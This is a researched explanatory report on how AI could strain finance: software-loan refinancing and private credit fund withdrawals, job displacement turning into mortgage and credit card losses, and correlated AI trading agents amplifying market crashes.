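Refinancing will be harder. About $65 billion of software loans come due in 2028 and 2029, and about $45 billion of that is rated B- or lower, well below investment grade. Yields on software loans have risen above 13%, from around 9% early in the year, according to EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (2026). A borrower pays that yield only when it needs a new loan. At 13%, the company in the example would owe 91 a year in interest on its 700 of debt, but it earns only 70.

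### Withdrawals and redemption limits

Some private credit funds came under pressure before their loans did. Investors leave a listed BDC by selling their shares to someone else on the stock exchange. These shares fell about 10% between October 2025 and February 2026, and BDCs that had lent heavily to software companies did about 5 percentage points worse than those that had lent little.

Non-traded BDCs buy back their own shares each quarter at a price based on the manager's valuation of the loans. They usually limit each buyback to 5% of the shares. These funds hold about a quarter of BDCs' software loans.

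Investors in non-traded BDCs asked to withdraw 9.67% of the funds' net assets in the first quarter of 2026 and 11.12% in the second, according to Wang's *BDC Redemption Requests Exceed 10% in Q2*. The median fund received requests for only about 3.24% of its shares, so the pressure fell mostly on a few large funds. Wang found that software lending was the strongest driver of the requests. Several bankruptcies in 2025, including those of the auto-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor, had also worried investors.

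| Fund | Requests, second quarter of 2026 | Requests, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl Credit Income | 18.8% of shares | 16.8% |
| Blue Owl Technology Income | 38.1% | 39% |
| Goldman Sachs' GS Credit | 3.2% | 2% |

These figures, from KSL, suggest that the pressure is easing except where investors worry most about technology loans. Blue Owl said most of the requests at its larger fund came from investors whose earlier requests it had not fully met.

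A withdrawal limit slows a run by giving the fund time. If investors want to redeem 20% of the shares and the limit is 5%, each gets 25% of what they asked for and has to ask again next quarter. The fund can raise most of the money from interest, loan repayments and bank credit lines, so it does not have to sell a fifth of its loans in a few weeks.

An investor who needs $10,000 and expects the fund to pay a quarter of any withdrawal request has a good reason to ask for $40,000. The fund then reports alarmingly high withdrawal requests, and other investors may ask for their money too before the queue gets longer.

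An out-of-date valuation gives investors a stronger reason to leave. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and values its loans at $1,000 a share, although they would sell for only $900. If investors cash out 50 shares at $1,000 each, the remaining shares are worth only $800. If the fund limits withdrawals to 20 shares in the first year, the rest are worth $875. The limit reduces the loss for investors who stay, but those who leave still do better.

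Fang, Goldstein and Zeng (2026) conclude in *The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds* that limits on withdrawals do not remove investors' incentive to run. In the funds they studied, cash and loan repayments were too small to fund repeated withdrawals of 5% a quarter, and new investment fell sharply just as withdrawals rose. The funds sold loans, borrowed and delayed payments, which imposed costs on the remaining investors.

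Managers may also feel they have to pay out more than the limit to protect their reputation. Avalos and colleagues note that one large non-traded BDC did so for the first time in early 2026. Paying out more may calm investors for a quarter, but it uses cash the fund may need in the next one.

In May the Federal Reserve called the risks from further withdrawals "limited and manageable" (Bloomberg, *Fed Sees Private Credit Redemptions as 'Manageable' Risks*, 2026), but warned that riskier borrowers might find it harder to get credit. According to 樊, the Fed's November report found that BDC prices had slipped, funds were still limiting withdrawals, and more money was leaving than arriving. Fund managers are more hopeful. *After a tough year, are private credit funds and BDCs in line* (Kelly, 2026) cites an analyst who met with them and thought requests could fall below 5% by the first half of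 2027. The managers earn fees from these funds, so their optimism is weak evidence.

For software companies, a shrinking fund is a problem even if it never suffers a run. It has less money to renew their loans.

### How far the losses could spread

Europe looks fairly safe from direct losses. *Stress in global private credit markets* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026), a study in the ECB's May stability review, estimated euro area banks' exposure to private credit at €62.5 billion, or 0.2% of their total assets. Insurers had about €211 billion (2.3% of their assets) and pension funds €52 billion (1.4%). A few large institutions held much of this exposure.

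The economists then simulated a severe shock. They assumed that 30% of software loans would default and lose 80% of their value, a 24% loss across all software loans. They also assumed that 10% of other private credit would default and lose half its value, a 5% loss overall. Banks lost at most 1.3% of their equity, even when share prices also fell 30% and high-yield bonds 25%. Insurers and pension funds lost more, mostly from the assumed fall in share prices rather than from the loans.

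American funds would fare much worse on those assumptions. A fund with a fifth of its lending in software would lose 8.8% of its loans' value, or 17.6% of its own capital if it had borrowed an amount equal to that capital. With the same borrowing, a fund that lent only to software companies would lose 48% of its capital. Losses on all $500 billion of software loans would total $120 billion, but long-term investors would bear most of that, and many of them cannot withdraw their money.

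Cera and colleagues also compared private credit with the subprime mortgages behind the 2008 crisis. American private credit was about 4.7% of GDP at the end of 2024, while subprime mortgages were 10.9% in 2006. Private credit funds also borrow less. The comparison could be less reassuring if the funds lend much more to data centers.

Banks' links to private credit are harder to measure. The Financial Stability Board's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) counted about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit funds, including undrawn amounts. Commercial data suggested the true figure could be more than twice as large. Either amount would be small relative to banks' capital.

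Those figures leave out some of the ways a bank can lose money on the same borrower. A bank may lend to a fund, to the software company that borrows from the fund, and to the investors who own the fund. If the software company gets into trouble, it could draw on its credit line at the same time as the fund draws on its own to pay departing investors.

Regulators cannot easily add up these exposures, because they have no common definition of private credit and little information on individual loans. Managers value loans infrequently and with considerable discretion, and small rating agencies grade some of the loans that insurers buy. The FSB points out that private credit has never been through a long downturn at close to its current size.

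### Could established software companies profit from AI?

Many analysts think investors overreacted. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques 2026, with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian) argues that AI agents need reliable customer records, which companies such as Salesforce already hold. These records become more valuable as AI models become cheap and interchangeable. Yearly subscription revenue from Salesforce's own AI agents grew from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of their launch.

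Earnings forecasts for 2026 support this view. Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast for the software sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%, according to Jose. If customers were already replacing their software with AI on a large scale, that forecast should have fallen.

But the sector figures mostly describe large listed companies, while private credit funds lend mainly to mid-sized ones. Microsoft can sell AI to millions of existing customers. A heavily indebted company with one scheduling product has fewer options, and could lose business to Microsoft as well as to an AI developer. There is less evidence on that kind of borrower, but it is also fairly favorable. According to KSL, median revenue growth and cash flow margins among the software companies in Blue Owl Technology Finance's portfolio had been stable for four quarters. Those figures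 cover only the surviving borrowers of one lender, which has an interest in reporting good results.

Good earnings now are also weak evidence of how a software company will be doing when its loans fall due. In early February, Thomson Reuters reported results in line with forecasts and raised its dividend, but its shares kept falling. Ben Snider, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, said at the time that short-term earnings would often be unable to disprove the long-term risk. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centers could make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional software. Soon after that, lenders will have to decide whether to renew the loans that fall due in 2028.

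## Could job losses from AI turn into loan losses?

Households borrow against their pay, much as software companies borrow against their subscription revenue. If AI took over enough well-paid work, banks could lose money on mortgages and credit cards too.

### From a layoff to a missed payment

Suppose an insurance company replaces a claims manager who earns $150,000 a year with an AI system that costs $30,000. The manager puts off a kitchen renovation, lives on savings and unemployment benefits for several months, and then takes a job that pays $70,000. The builder who would have done the kitchen has less work and may also lay someone off. If the manager's mortgage, car loan and credit card payments come to $60,000 a year, the new salary cannot cover them after tax, and a lender takes a loss.

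All of this happens in ordinary recessions, but most people who lose their jobs then can expect to find similar work when the economy recovers. The claims manager's job may never come back, and other insurers may be cutting the same job in the same year.

Layoffs reduce spending, which can lead to more layoffs. If every 100 layoffs lead to 40 more, an initial 100 lead to a total of about 167. If every 100 lead to 80 more, the total is 500. The total grows without limit only if every 100 layoffs lead to at least 100 more. Companies that lose sales might also buy more AI to protect their profits, which would raise the number of further layoffs.

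### Why high earners matter

Much of the work that AI does best is office work, and well-paid office workers account for a large part of American consumer spending. Estimates of the richest fifth's share range from 47% to 65%, depending on the survey. Xupeng Chen used these estimates in the March 2026 first version of what is now Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026). At those shares, a 10% fall in the richest fifth's income would cut total consumer spending by 4.7% to 6.5%. Consumer spending fell by 5% in the recession of 2007–2009.

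The calculation assumes that high earners cut their spending in proportion to their income. Many of them have savings, and some own shares that AI might make more valuable, so the true effect is probably smaller. A 10% fall in the whole group's income is also a very large shock, which would happen if, for example, one in five of these households lost half its income.

Banks charge prime borrowers little for risk and set aside little for losses on their loans, because these borrowers typically have high credit scores and made 20% down payments. But a credit score measures how reliably someone has repaid past debts, and doesn't measure whether AI can do their job.

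Chen's first version included a formula for how a loss of income affects defaults. In it, the yearly probability of default is Φ(−ln *r* / *σ*), where *r* is income divided by debt payments, *σ* measures how much income tends to vary (20% in the example), and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Chen's example borrower earns 1.5 times their debt payments. That household is very stretched, since two-thirds of its income goes to lenders. The table adds a more typical borrower, who earns 2.5 times their debt payments, as the claims manager did.

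| Income lost | Default probability, income 1.5 times payments | Default probability, income 2.5 times payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | Almost zero |
| 20% | 18.1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 30% | 40.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 93% | 13% |
| 75% | Almost certain | 99% |

A 20% pay cut for the typical borrower hardly affects the lender. Lenders are in danger when borrowers permanently lose half their income or more. So if AI only holds down raises, it will do little harm to mortgage lenders. The formula also leaves out borrowers' savings and the option of selling the house, and including them would lower its estimates.

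### The Citrini scenario

The best-known account of how job losses from AI could turn into loan losses is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay for investors that Citrini Research published on February 22, 2026. The firm developed the idea with Alap Shah, wrote the essay as if it were a memo from June 2028, and called it "a scenario, not a prediction."

In the scenario, American unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its October 2026 peak. AI keeps improving throughout. Companies lay off office workers, spend part of the savings on more AI, and can then lay off more. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen, so weak sales don't slow its AI purchases.

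In Citrini's scenario, the displaced workers find other jobs at much lower pay. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver, and newcomers like her push down existing drivers' pay. Software companies backed by private equity default in 2027. Lenders then begin to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market because the incomes behind its safest loans are shrinking. Citrini calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning that national output keeps growing but little of the money reaches consumers.

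After the essay came out, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 821 points, IBM lost nearly 13% and the investment firm KKR lost 9%, according to the newsletter writer Linas in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Linas attributes the whole fall to the essay, while Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay may have caused part of it. The asset manager Aberdeen Investments later added a downside case called "AI eats all the jobs" to its forecasts. The essay inspired the case, but Aberdeen considered the economics in its own version more coherent.

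Some of the essay's dates have now passed. Citrini's scenario put the S&P 500 close to 8,000 in October 2026, and the index did reach about 7,800. But the scenario also had the yield on 10-year government bonds starting to fall from 4.3% to 3.2% around the end of the year, as investors noticed that consumers were in trouble. Instead the yield was above 5% in early December, and investors were worried about inflation, which is nearly the opposite problem.

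Two days after the essay appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) pointed out that unemployment was only 4.28% and that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year. Flight argued that for AI to cause a lasting collapse in demand, several unlikely things would have to happen together:

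- Companies adopt AI much faster than they have so far.
- AI replaces nearly all human labor.
- Governments do nothing about it.
- The owners of AI find almost nothing to invest in.
- The supply of computing power grows without limit.

Flight's strongest point is that, in national accounting, everything an economy produces counts as spending by somebody, whether consumers, companies, governments or foreigners. Output therefore cannot boom while total demand collapses. This is correct, and it rules out the most dramatic reading of "Ghost GDP."

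Mortgage lenders could still take losses if total spending held up only because companies were buying chips while households bought less. A lender depends on each borrower's own income, and a data-center owner's profits don't replace a laid-off claims manager's salary.

Flight's list is also stricter than a financial crisis requires. The housing losses of 2008 happened without the collapse of nearly all employment. Job losses among a few million well-paid workers with large debts could seriously damage lenders, even if most other people kept their jobs.

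History offers some support for that worry. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky had raised the "Engels' pause," the economist Robert Allen's name for a period in Britain's industrial revolution when output per person grew but wages stagnated. Workers can therefore miss out on growth for decades. But British wages did not collapse, and a borrower whose pay stays flat can usually keep up with a fixed payment.

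### Displaced workers as lost customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why companies might keep automating even if they could all see that doing so was losing them customers.

Suppose ten companies sell to the same group of workers. One of them replaces an employee with AI and saves $30,000 a year. The employee then spends $60,000 less, which costs the ten companies $36,000 in profit. If they share that loss equally, the company that automated loses only $3,600 and is $26,400 better off, while the other nine lose $32,400 between them. If all ten do the same, each saves $30,000 but loses $36,000, which leaves both the owners and the ten replaced workers worse off.

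The trap gets worse with more competitors, because each company bears a smaller part of the harm it causes. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on automation could fix the problem, but a basic income, retraining or taxes on capital income could not. The likely reason is that those policies barely change what a company gains by cutting one more job.

The example leaves out what happens to the money saved. If the companies' owners and the AI supplier spent it in the same ten shops, sales would recover. The pessimists and Citadel disagree mainly on this point, and to address it the models include the assumption that owners spend less of their income than workers do.

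A model by Phurich Rungcharoenkitkul, the economist behind the BIS contest model of AI investment, makes that assumption. In this newer BIS model, AI gradually takes over tasks from workers, who spend most of what they earn, and the income goes to capital owners, who spend a smaller share of theirs. Companies pay to automate another task only if they expect enough customers. Depending on its settings, the model produces one of four outcomes.

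| Outcome | Growth in output | Workers' share of income | Natural interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Little affected | Unchanged |
| Limited productivity boost | Somewhat higher, permanently | Falls less than in a bottleneck | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls toward zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below its old trend | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then drops below its old level |

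(The natural interest rate is the one that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it.)

In the bottleneck case, displaced workers spend less, so companies eventually find that automating the next task would be unprofitable. Citrini's scenario has no such brake. The BIS projections run to 2060 and lead to slow growth rather than a crash. But they cover gradual changes in growth, wages and interest rates, not loan defaults. Lenders could still have two or three very bad years during a bottleneck that would barely show on a 35-year chart.

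*In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2024) simulates the economy and finds that even a moderate increase in AI capital per worker could leave many more people without enough work.

Chen's March 2026 version came closest to a formal model of Citrini's story. In its "displacement spiral," job losses reduce demand, which squeezes profits and pushes companies to automate faster. Chen assumed that people spend 85 cents of each extra dollar of wages but 15 cents of each extra dollar of profit. Each percentage point of national income that moves from wages to profits would then cut consumption by 0.7% of GDP. Chen acknowledged that other research puts spending out of profits at 30 to 40 cents per dollar. At 35 cents, the cut would be 0.5% of GDP.

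The result depends mainly on whether the economy creates new tasks for workers as fast as AI removes old ones. When AI capability grows by 5% a year in the model, new tasks roughly keep up. At 20%, workers' share of income drops substantially within ten years, and consumption falls by 5% to 12%. Nobody knows how to convert real measurements of AI progress into this scale, which is a serious weakness because the result depends so much on the growth rate.

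Chen also ran 2,000 simulations with randomly chosen settings. The typical run ended well, but about 14% of runs produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30%. That share depends on the range of settings Chen allowed, so it is not a forecast of the chance of a crisis.

On December 1, 2026, Shuchen Meng and Chen replaced the paper with a much narrower one, which drops the spiral and covers how much job loss the existing employment studies can rule out.

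### What the employment data show

Most of these studies rank occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, then check whether employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen behind the rest. Many find no clear decline.

The most precise evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used such data on about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. It found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. But the records stop in 2024, before AI agents could do much office work without help.

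Young Americans look worse off. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records covering millions of workers to compare age groups within the same companies, so that a company's general troubles would not distort the result. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. An August 2026 estimate put the gap for the youngest exposed workers at 19%.

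A 19% gap is large, but it is limited evidence of future mortgage losses because few people under 25 own a home. If companies mainly hire fewer beginners, people who already have mortgages keep their jobs and go on paying. The first losses would more likely come from student loans, car loans and credit cards. Lenders would have much more reason to worry if the gap spread to workers in their forties.

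Slower growth in exposed occupations can also have causes other than AI. Chen's first version compared 22 broad occupation groups and found that wages had risen more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI. But wages in the same occupations had already been falling behind between 2015 and 2019, before today's AI chatbots existed. After Chen allowed for the earlier trend, the remaining slowdown was small enough to be due to chance.

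Studies that find no effect deserve the same suspicion. In the new paper, Meng and Chen test whether published results are precise enough to rule out the possibility that companies turned every hour workers say AI saves them into job cuts. In their recalculation of a comparison by Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research center, full conversion would give an effect of 0.36 per unit of working time spent using AI. The data are compatible with effects up to 0.39, so they do not rule out full conversion.

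Roughly speaking, if workers in one occupation spend 10% more of their time using AI than workers in another, full conversion would leave the first occupation with about 3.5% fewer jobs. The study could have missed a loss of that size, which would be large if it happened across many office occupations but is still far from Citrini's 10.2% unemployment. The result doesn't rule out considerable displacement today, and it doesn't show what would happen if people used AI for half of their working day.

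Meng and Chen acknowledge that they chose some of their methods after seeing the data. Their conclusion also depends on assumptions about how exposure translates into hours of AI use. Better records of who uses AI, and for how long, would help more than another study of the same kind.

In the AI-exposed American industries where BIS found slower job growth, productivity grew faster. More companies were also telling investors that they planned to replace labor with AI, though this is weak evidence because executives have a reason to promise lower costs. A BIS bulletin in July reported early signs that the job market was weakening in the countries most exposed to AI. Together, the data fit a slow start to displacement better than no displacement.

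### How large would the loan losses be?

Suppose one million American homeowners, each with a $300,000 mortgage, lose their jobs to AI. If 20% of them default, the defaulted loans total $60 billion. If lenders lose 35% of that, the loss is $21 billion, or about 0.16% of the $13 trillion mortgage market. American banks could easily absorb it, since it is about 1% of their capital of more than $2 trillion.

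The 35% is already pessimistic for prime borrowers. Suppose the owner bought a $375,000 house with $75,000 down and a $300,000 loan. If the price holds, an owner who cannot pay will normally sell the house, repay the loan and avoid default. To lose 35%, the lender would have to recover only $195,000. If foreclosure, repairs and selling costs take 15% of the sale price, the house would have to sell for about $229,000, or 39% less than the owner paid.

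House prices have fallen like that in American cities before. Chen noted in the first version that they dropped 40% in Detroit when carmakers collapsed in the 2000s, and 30% in Houston after the energy bust of the 1980s, when many local savings banks failed. Neither fall caused a national crisis. AI layoffs would probably hit San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Austin first, because many technology and finance workers live there.

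Job losses, defaults and house prices would therefore tend to get worse together.

| Case | Homeowners displaced | Share who default | Loss on each default | Lenders' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices hold up | 1 million | 10% | 5% | $1.5 billion |
| The basic example | 1 million | 20% | 35% | $21 billion |
| More displacement | 5 million | 20% | 35% | $105 billion |
| More displacement and a housing slump | 5 million | 40% | 50% | $300 billion |

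In the last case, five million people lose their jobs, or about 3% of American workers. That is five times as many as in the basic example, but lenders lose 14 times as much. A loss of $300 billion would wipe out some banks and make the rest reluctant to lend, although it would probably not use up the banking system's capital.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies under government control, guarantee about half of American mortgages, so much of the loss on mortgages would fall on them and possibly on taxpayers. But they cannot buy very large loans, and banks keep many of those themselves. The highest earners in the most expensive cities tend to have such loans, so a bank that specializes in wealthy technology workers could be in trouble even if average mortgage losses nationwide were low.

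Credit card losses would come sooner because no house secures the debt. If each of the million displaced owners also owed $20,000 on cards and personal loans, 40% of them defaulted, and lenders recovered a fifth of the defaulted debt, the loss would be another $6.4 billion. Banks would bear most of it directly.

These estimates cover only the people whom AI displaces. A builder who loses work because a displaced worker cancels a kitchen renovation may also have a mortgage, and smaller savings than the displaced worker. Losses on loans to people like the builder are hard to estimate, and in a severe case they could exceed losses on loans to displaced workers.

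### What could break the chain

Slow adoption would give borrowers time to adjust. Citadel argued in February that companies take years to reorganize around a new technology, and that daily use of AI at work had been stable. But Epoch AI has since reported that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

In April, Flight (2026) made a stronger version of the case in *The Economics of Intelligence*, arguing that the computing power a task needs grows with the square of its complexity, so a shortage of chips and electricity could protect many jobs. A task twice as complex would need four times as much computing. But Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, which weakens the argument. At that rate, the same money would buy work about 3.6 times as complex after one year. Still, high rents for chips suggest that computing is scarce now, which may delay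 layoffs even if it cannot prevent them.

New jobs have followed every earlier wave of automation. Citadel Securities expects people to keep doing work that involves physical skills, trust or legal responsibility, and noted that data centers were already creating construction jobs. Citrini argues that AI could learn many of the new jobs too. Nobody can know in advance who is right, but how soon people find new work matters more to a lender than how many jobs there eventually are. For example, a claims manager may find a good new career after two years of retraining, but American lenders can usually start foreclosure after about four months of missed payments.

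Lower prices would help households, but not with their debts. Suppose a family earns $100,000 and pays $40,000 a year on its loans. If its pay and all prices fall by 10%, the same groceries take the same share of its income, but its loan payments take 44% instead of 40%. After those payments it has $50,000 left, which buys what $55,600 did before, when it had $60,000 left. The prices of housing, health care and education might also fall less than others.

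When companies save money on wages, some of it is spent elsewhere. In the example of the claims manager, the insurer saves $120,000 a year. If its owners spend 35 cents of each dollar, they spend $42,000 more. The manager, whose pay has fallen by $80,000, spends about $68,000 less, using Chen's figure of 85 cents per dollar. Investment, taxes and the AI company's own spending could fill the remaining gap of $26,000, which is a good reason to doubt an endless spiral. But a government would have to step in to move some of the money to the people who owe the debts.

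The pandemic is the best evidence that governments can keep job losses from turning into loan losses. American unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, higher than in Citrini's scenario, but the expected wave of foreclosures never came. Congress sent money to households, raised unemployment benefits and let borrowers with government-backed mortgages pause their payments for months.

Job losses from AI would be harder to cushion than those from the pandemic. The pandemic was temporary, so it made sense to let borrowers pause payments until they could go back to work. Pausing the payments of someone whose profession has disappeared only postpones the default. Regular unemployment benefits also replace a much smaller share of pay for high earners than for lower earners, because most states cap them well below $1,000 a week. Interest-rate cuts would help less than usual, since banks rarely refinance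 someone without a job. Voters might also be slow to support aid for people who until recently earned $180,000 a year.

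## Could trading programs that behave alike cause a crash?

Share prices can collapse if enough investors try to sell within the same few minutes. Trading programs have contributed to several crashes since the 1980s. AI could add to the danger by leading many more traders to the same decision at the same time.

### Why AI might make trades more alike

At the end of September 2026, the American brokerage Robinhood began letting its roughly 29 million customers use AI agents that can trade for them. Customers give instructions in plain English and choose among models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is free until the end of the year, so many customers will probably pick it. If 100,000 of them ask it what to do after bad news about a company, a large share may get the same advice.

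Banks and funds also buy much of their market data from the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global, according to Danielsson and Uthemann's *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024). Danielsson and Uthemann expect midsized banks to buy ready-made AI from a small number of vendors too, because building their own costs too much. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, the three largest model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, and the three largest cloud providers for 73% of the cloud providers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024).

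Developers also train their models on much of the same text and reward them for the kinds of answers people prefer. Models from rival companies may therefore respond to news in similar ways. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

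### The arithmetic of correlated orders

Suppose 20 traders each send a random order to buy or sell. Each order has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of *σ*. The variance of their total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

*nσ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of traders and *ρ* is the correlation between any two orders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If the orders are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, times one trader's, because most purchases and sales cancel out. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance is 20 × 16.2 = 324 times *σ*², so the standard deviation is 18 times one trader's. That is close to the maximum of 20, when all the traders act as one.

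| Correlation between orders | Swing in the total, 20 traders | Swing in the total, 1,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 318 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 895 |

(The swings are standard deviations, in multiples of one trader's.)

With 1,000 traders, even a correlation of 0.1 between their trades makes their combined trades swing ten times as much as they would if the traders were independent. Other investors have to absorb the trades that do not cancel out, and they will do so only at a price that attracts them.

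The average order, which is the total divided by *n*, has a variance of (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*n* + *ρσ*². Adding traders shrinks the first term almost to nothing but leaves *ρσ*² unchanged. Ross and colleagues call *ρσ*² a floor and tried to measure it. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in how far the price was from the asset's true value, how the price had moved recently, and what analysts thought. They removed the part of each order that the gap between price and value explained, then compared what was left. However many models they averaged, about half of a single model's variance remained, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5.

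More capable models agreed with one another more. Two models from the same company agreed no more than two from different companies, so using several vendors might do little to keep traders from behaving alike. The evidence is thin, since seven models make only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. The researchers also averaged five answers from each model before comparing the models. Averaging removes random variation that real trades would include, so the correlation between single decisions is probably lower.

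### A model of when investors run

Selling spreads most easily when each investor would be safe if the others held on. Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, an economist at the Bank of Canada, model this as a game in which every investor must choose at the same moment whether to run (sell the asset or withdraw funding) or stay.

An investor who stays pays a cost *c*, such as the interest on money borrowed to hold the position, and receives *b* if there is no crisis. An investor who runs neither gains nor loses. The market's resilience, *θ*, is the share of investors who would have to run to cause a crisis.

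| | Fewer than *θ* run (no crisis) | More than *θ* run (crisis) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| Run | 0 | 0 |

Nobody knows *θ* exactly, but each investor has an estimate and runs if it falls below a cut-off. An investor right at the cut-off treats every share of others running, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that a share smaller than *θ* runs is then *θ*, so staying is worth *bθ* − *c* on average. Running is worth zero, so the cut-off is *θ* = *c*/*b*, where the two choices are worth the same. If *c* is 2 and *b* is 5, a crisis happens whenever resilience is below 0.4.

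One way AI could change this is by giving investors more precise estimates of *θ*. The threshold would stay at 0.4, but behavior would become all-or-nothing. With vague estimates, a few investors run from a safe market and a few stay in a failing one, whereas with precise estimates everyone stays when *θ* is above 0.4 and runs when it is below.

Shared information makes coordination easier. If investors rely mostly on the same public signal, the same market conditions can lead either to everyone staying invested or to a run, depending on what investors expect one another to do. A false rumor could then set off a run.

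Speed moves the threshold itself. Suppose humans who try to run succeed only with probability *p*, while AI traders always do. If AI traders make up a share *μ* of investors, the threshold becomes

*θ** = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*]

If half of human attempts to sell fail, the threshold is 0.2 without AI, 0.3 when half the investors are AI, and 0.4 when all of them are. A failed attempt to sell takes no money out of the market, so slow traders unintentionally protect it. Replacing them with AI removes that protection, so a crisis can occur in markets that used to be safe.

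Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably calm markets on ordinary days but make crises more severe, and that a crisis that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. Their equations support the claim about severity, since nearly everybody runs once resilience falls below the threshold. They don't show that crises would be faster, because everyone in the game moves once, at the same time. The claim about speed rests on a separate argument, that each investor wants to sell before the others do.

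The result about speed also depends on how slow the human traders are. A market of equally fast humans would have the same threshold as one run entirely by AI. Trading firms have used fast programs for decades, so some of this change has presumably happened already.

### Three crashes before modern AI

In October 1987, many American pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fell to limit their losses. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million sets a floor of $80 million and holds three times the difference, or $60 million, in shares. If share prices fall 10%, the fund is worth $94 million and the rule allows it only $42 million in shares. It has to sell $12 million, more than a fifth of its remaining shares. The Brady Commission, the official inquiry into that month's crash, estimated that funds worth $60 billion to $90 billion used portfolio insurance.

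On October 19, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%. Buyers were scarce partly because investors couldn't tell automatic selling from selling based on new information. The next morning the Federal Reserve promised to supply cash to the financial system, and it pressed banks to keep lending to brokers. Prices steadied, and no recession followed.

In August 2007, hedge funds that used similar statistical methods to buy some shares and bet against others suffered losses. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, also a co-author of the Ross study, reconstructed a simple version of the strategy. It lost nearly 7% over three days, even though the wider market rose on two of them, then gained almost 6% on the fourth. They suggested that one large fund had sold in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage debt, and moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds had borrowed heavily,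 so they sold too.

A fund running the strategy at five times its capital would have lost about a third of that capital in three days. If it had sold at the end of the third day, it would have missed the rebound. The losses stopped when the selling stopped, and Goldman Sachs and outside investors put $3 billion into one of Goldman's damaged funds.

The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, took minutes. A mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions for seconds, passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. Their trades raised the volume, so the mutual fund company's program sold faster.

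At its lowest, the Dow was about 9% below the previous day's close, a loss of nearly $1 trillion. An automatic safeguard then paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes.

All of these programs followed rigid rules, and the selling stopped once investors with different views had the time or the cash to buy. A language model can read the news and notice that a price is absurd, so it might be a better buyer in a crash than the programs of 2010. It could also add to the selling by reacting to the same news as everyone else.

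### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

The early evidence was reassuring. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, tested language models in classic herding experiments that economists had run with people. In such experiments, participants trade in turn. Each sees the earlier trades and gets a private, possibly wrong, hint about what the asset is worth. Because the price already reflects the earlier trades, a trader usually does better by following the hint than by following the crowd.

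The models followed their hints 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people. They ignored their hints and copied one another in 0% to 9% of cases, compared with roughly 20% for people. But the models did copy one another when Hansen and Lee told them to maximize profit in settings where copying was profitable. Many people who use AI to trade would give it that instruction.

The design also gives each trader a private hint, but programs that all read the same news have much less private information to follow. Ross and colleagues tested the effect of shared news in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models and the rest bought and sold at random. With neutral news, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language models rose.

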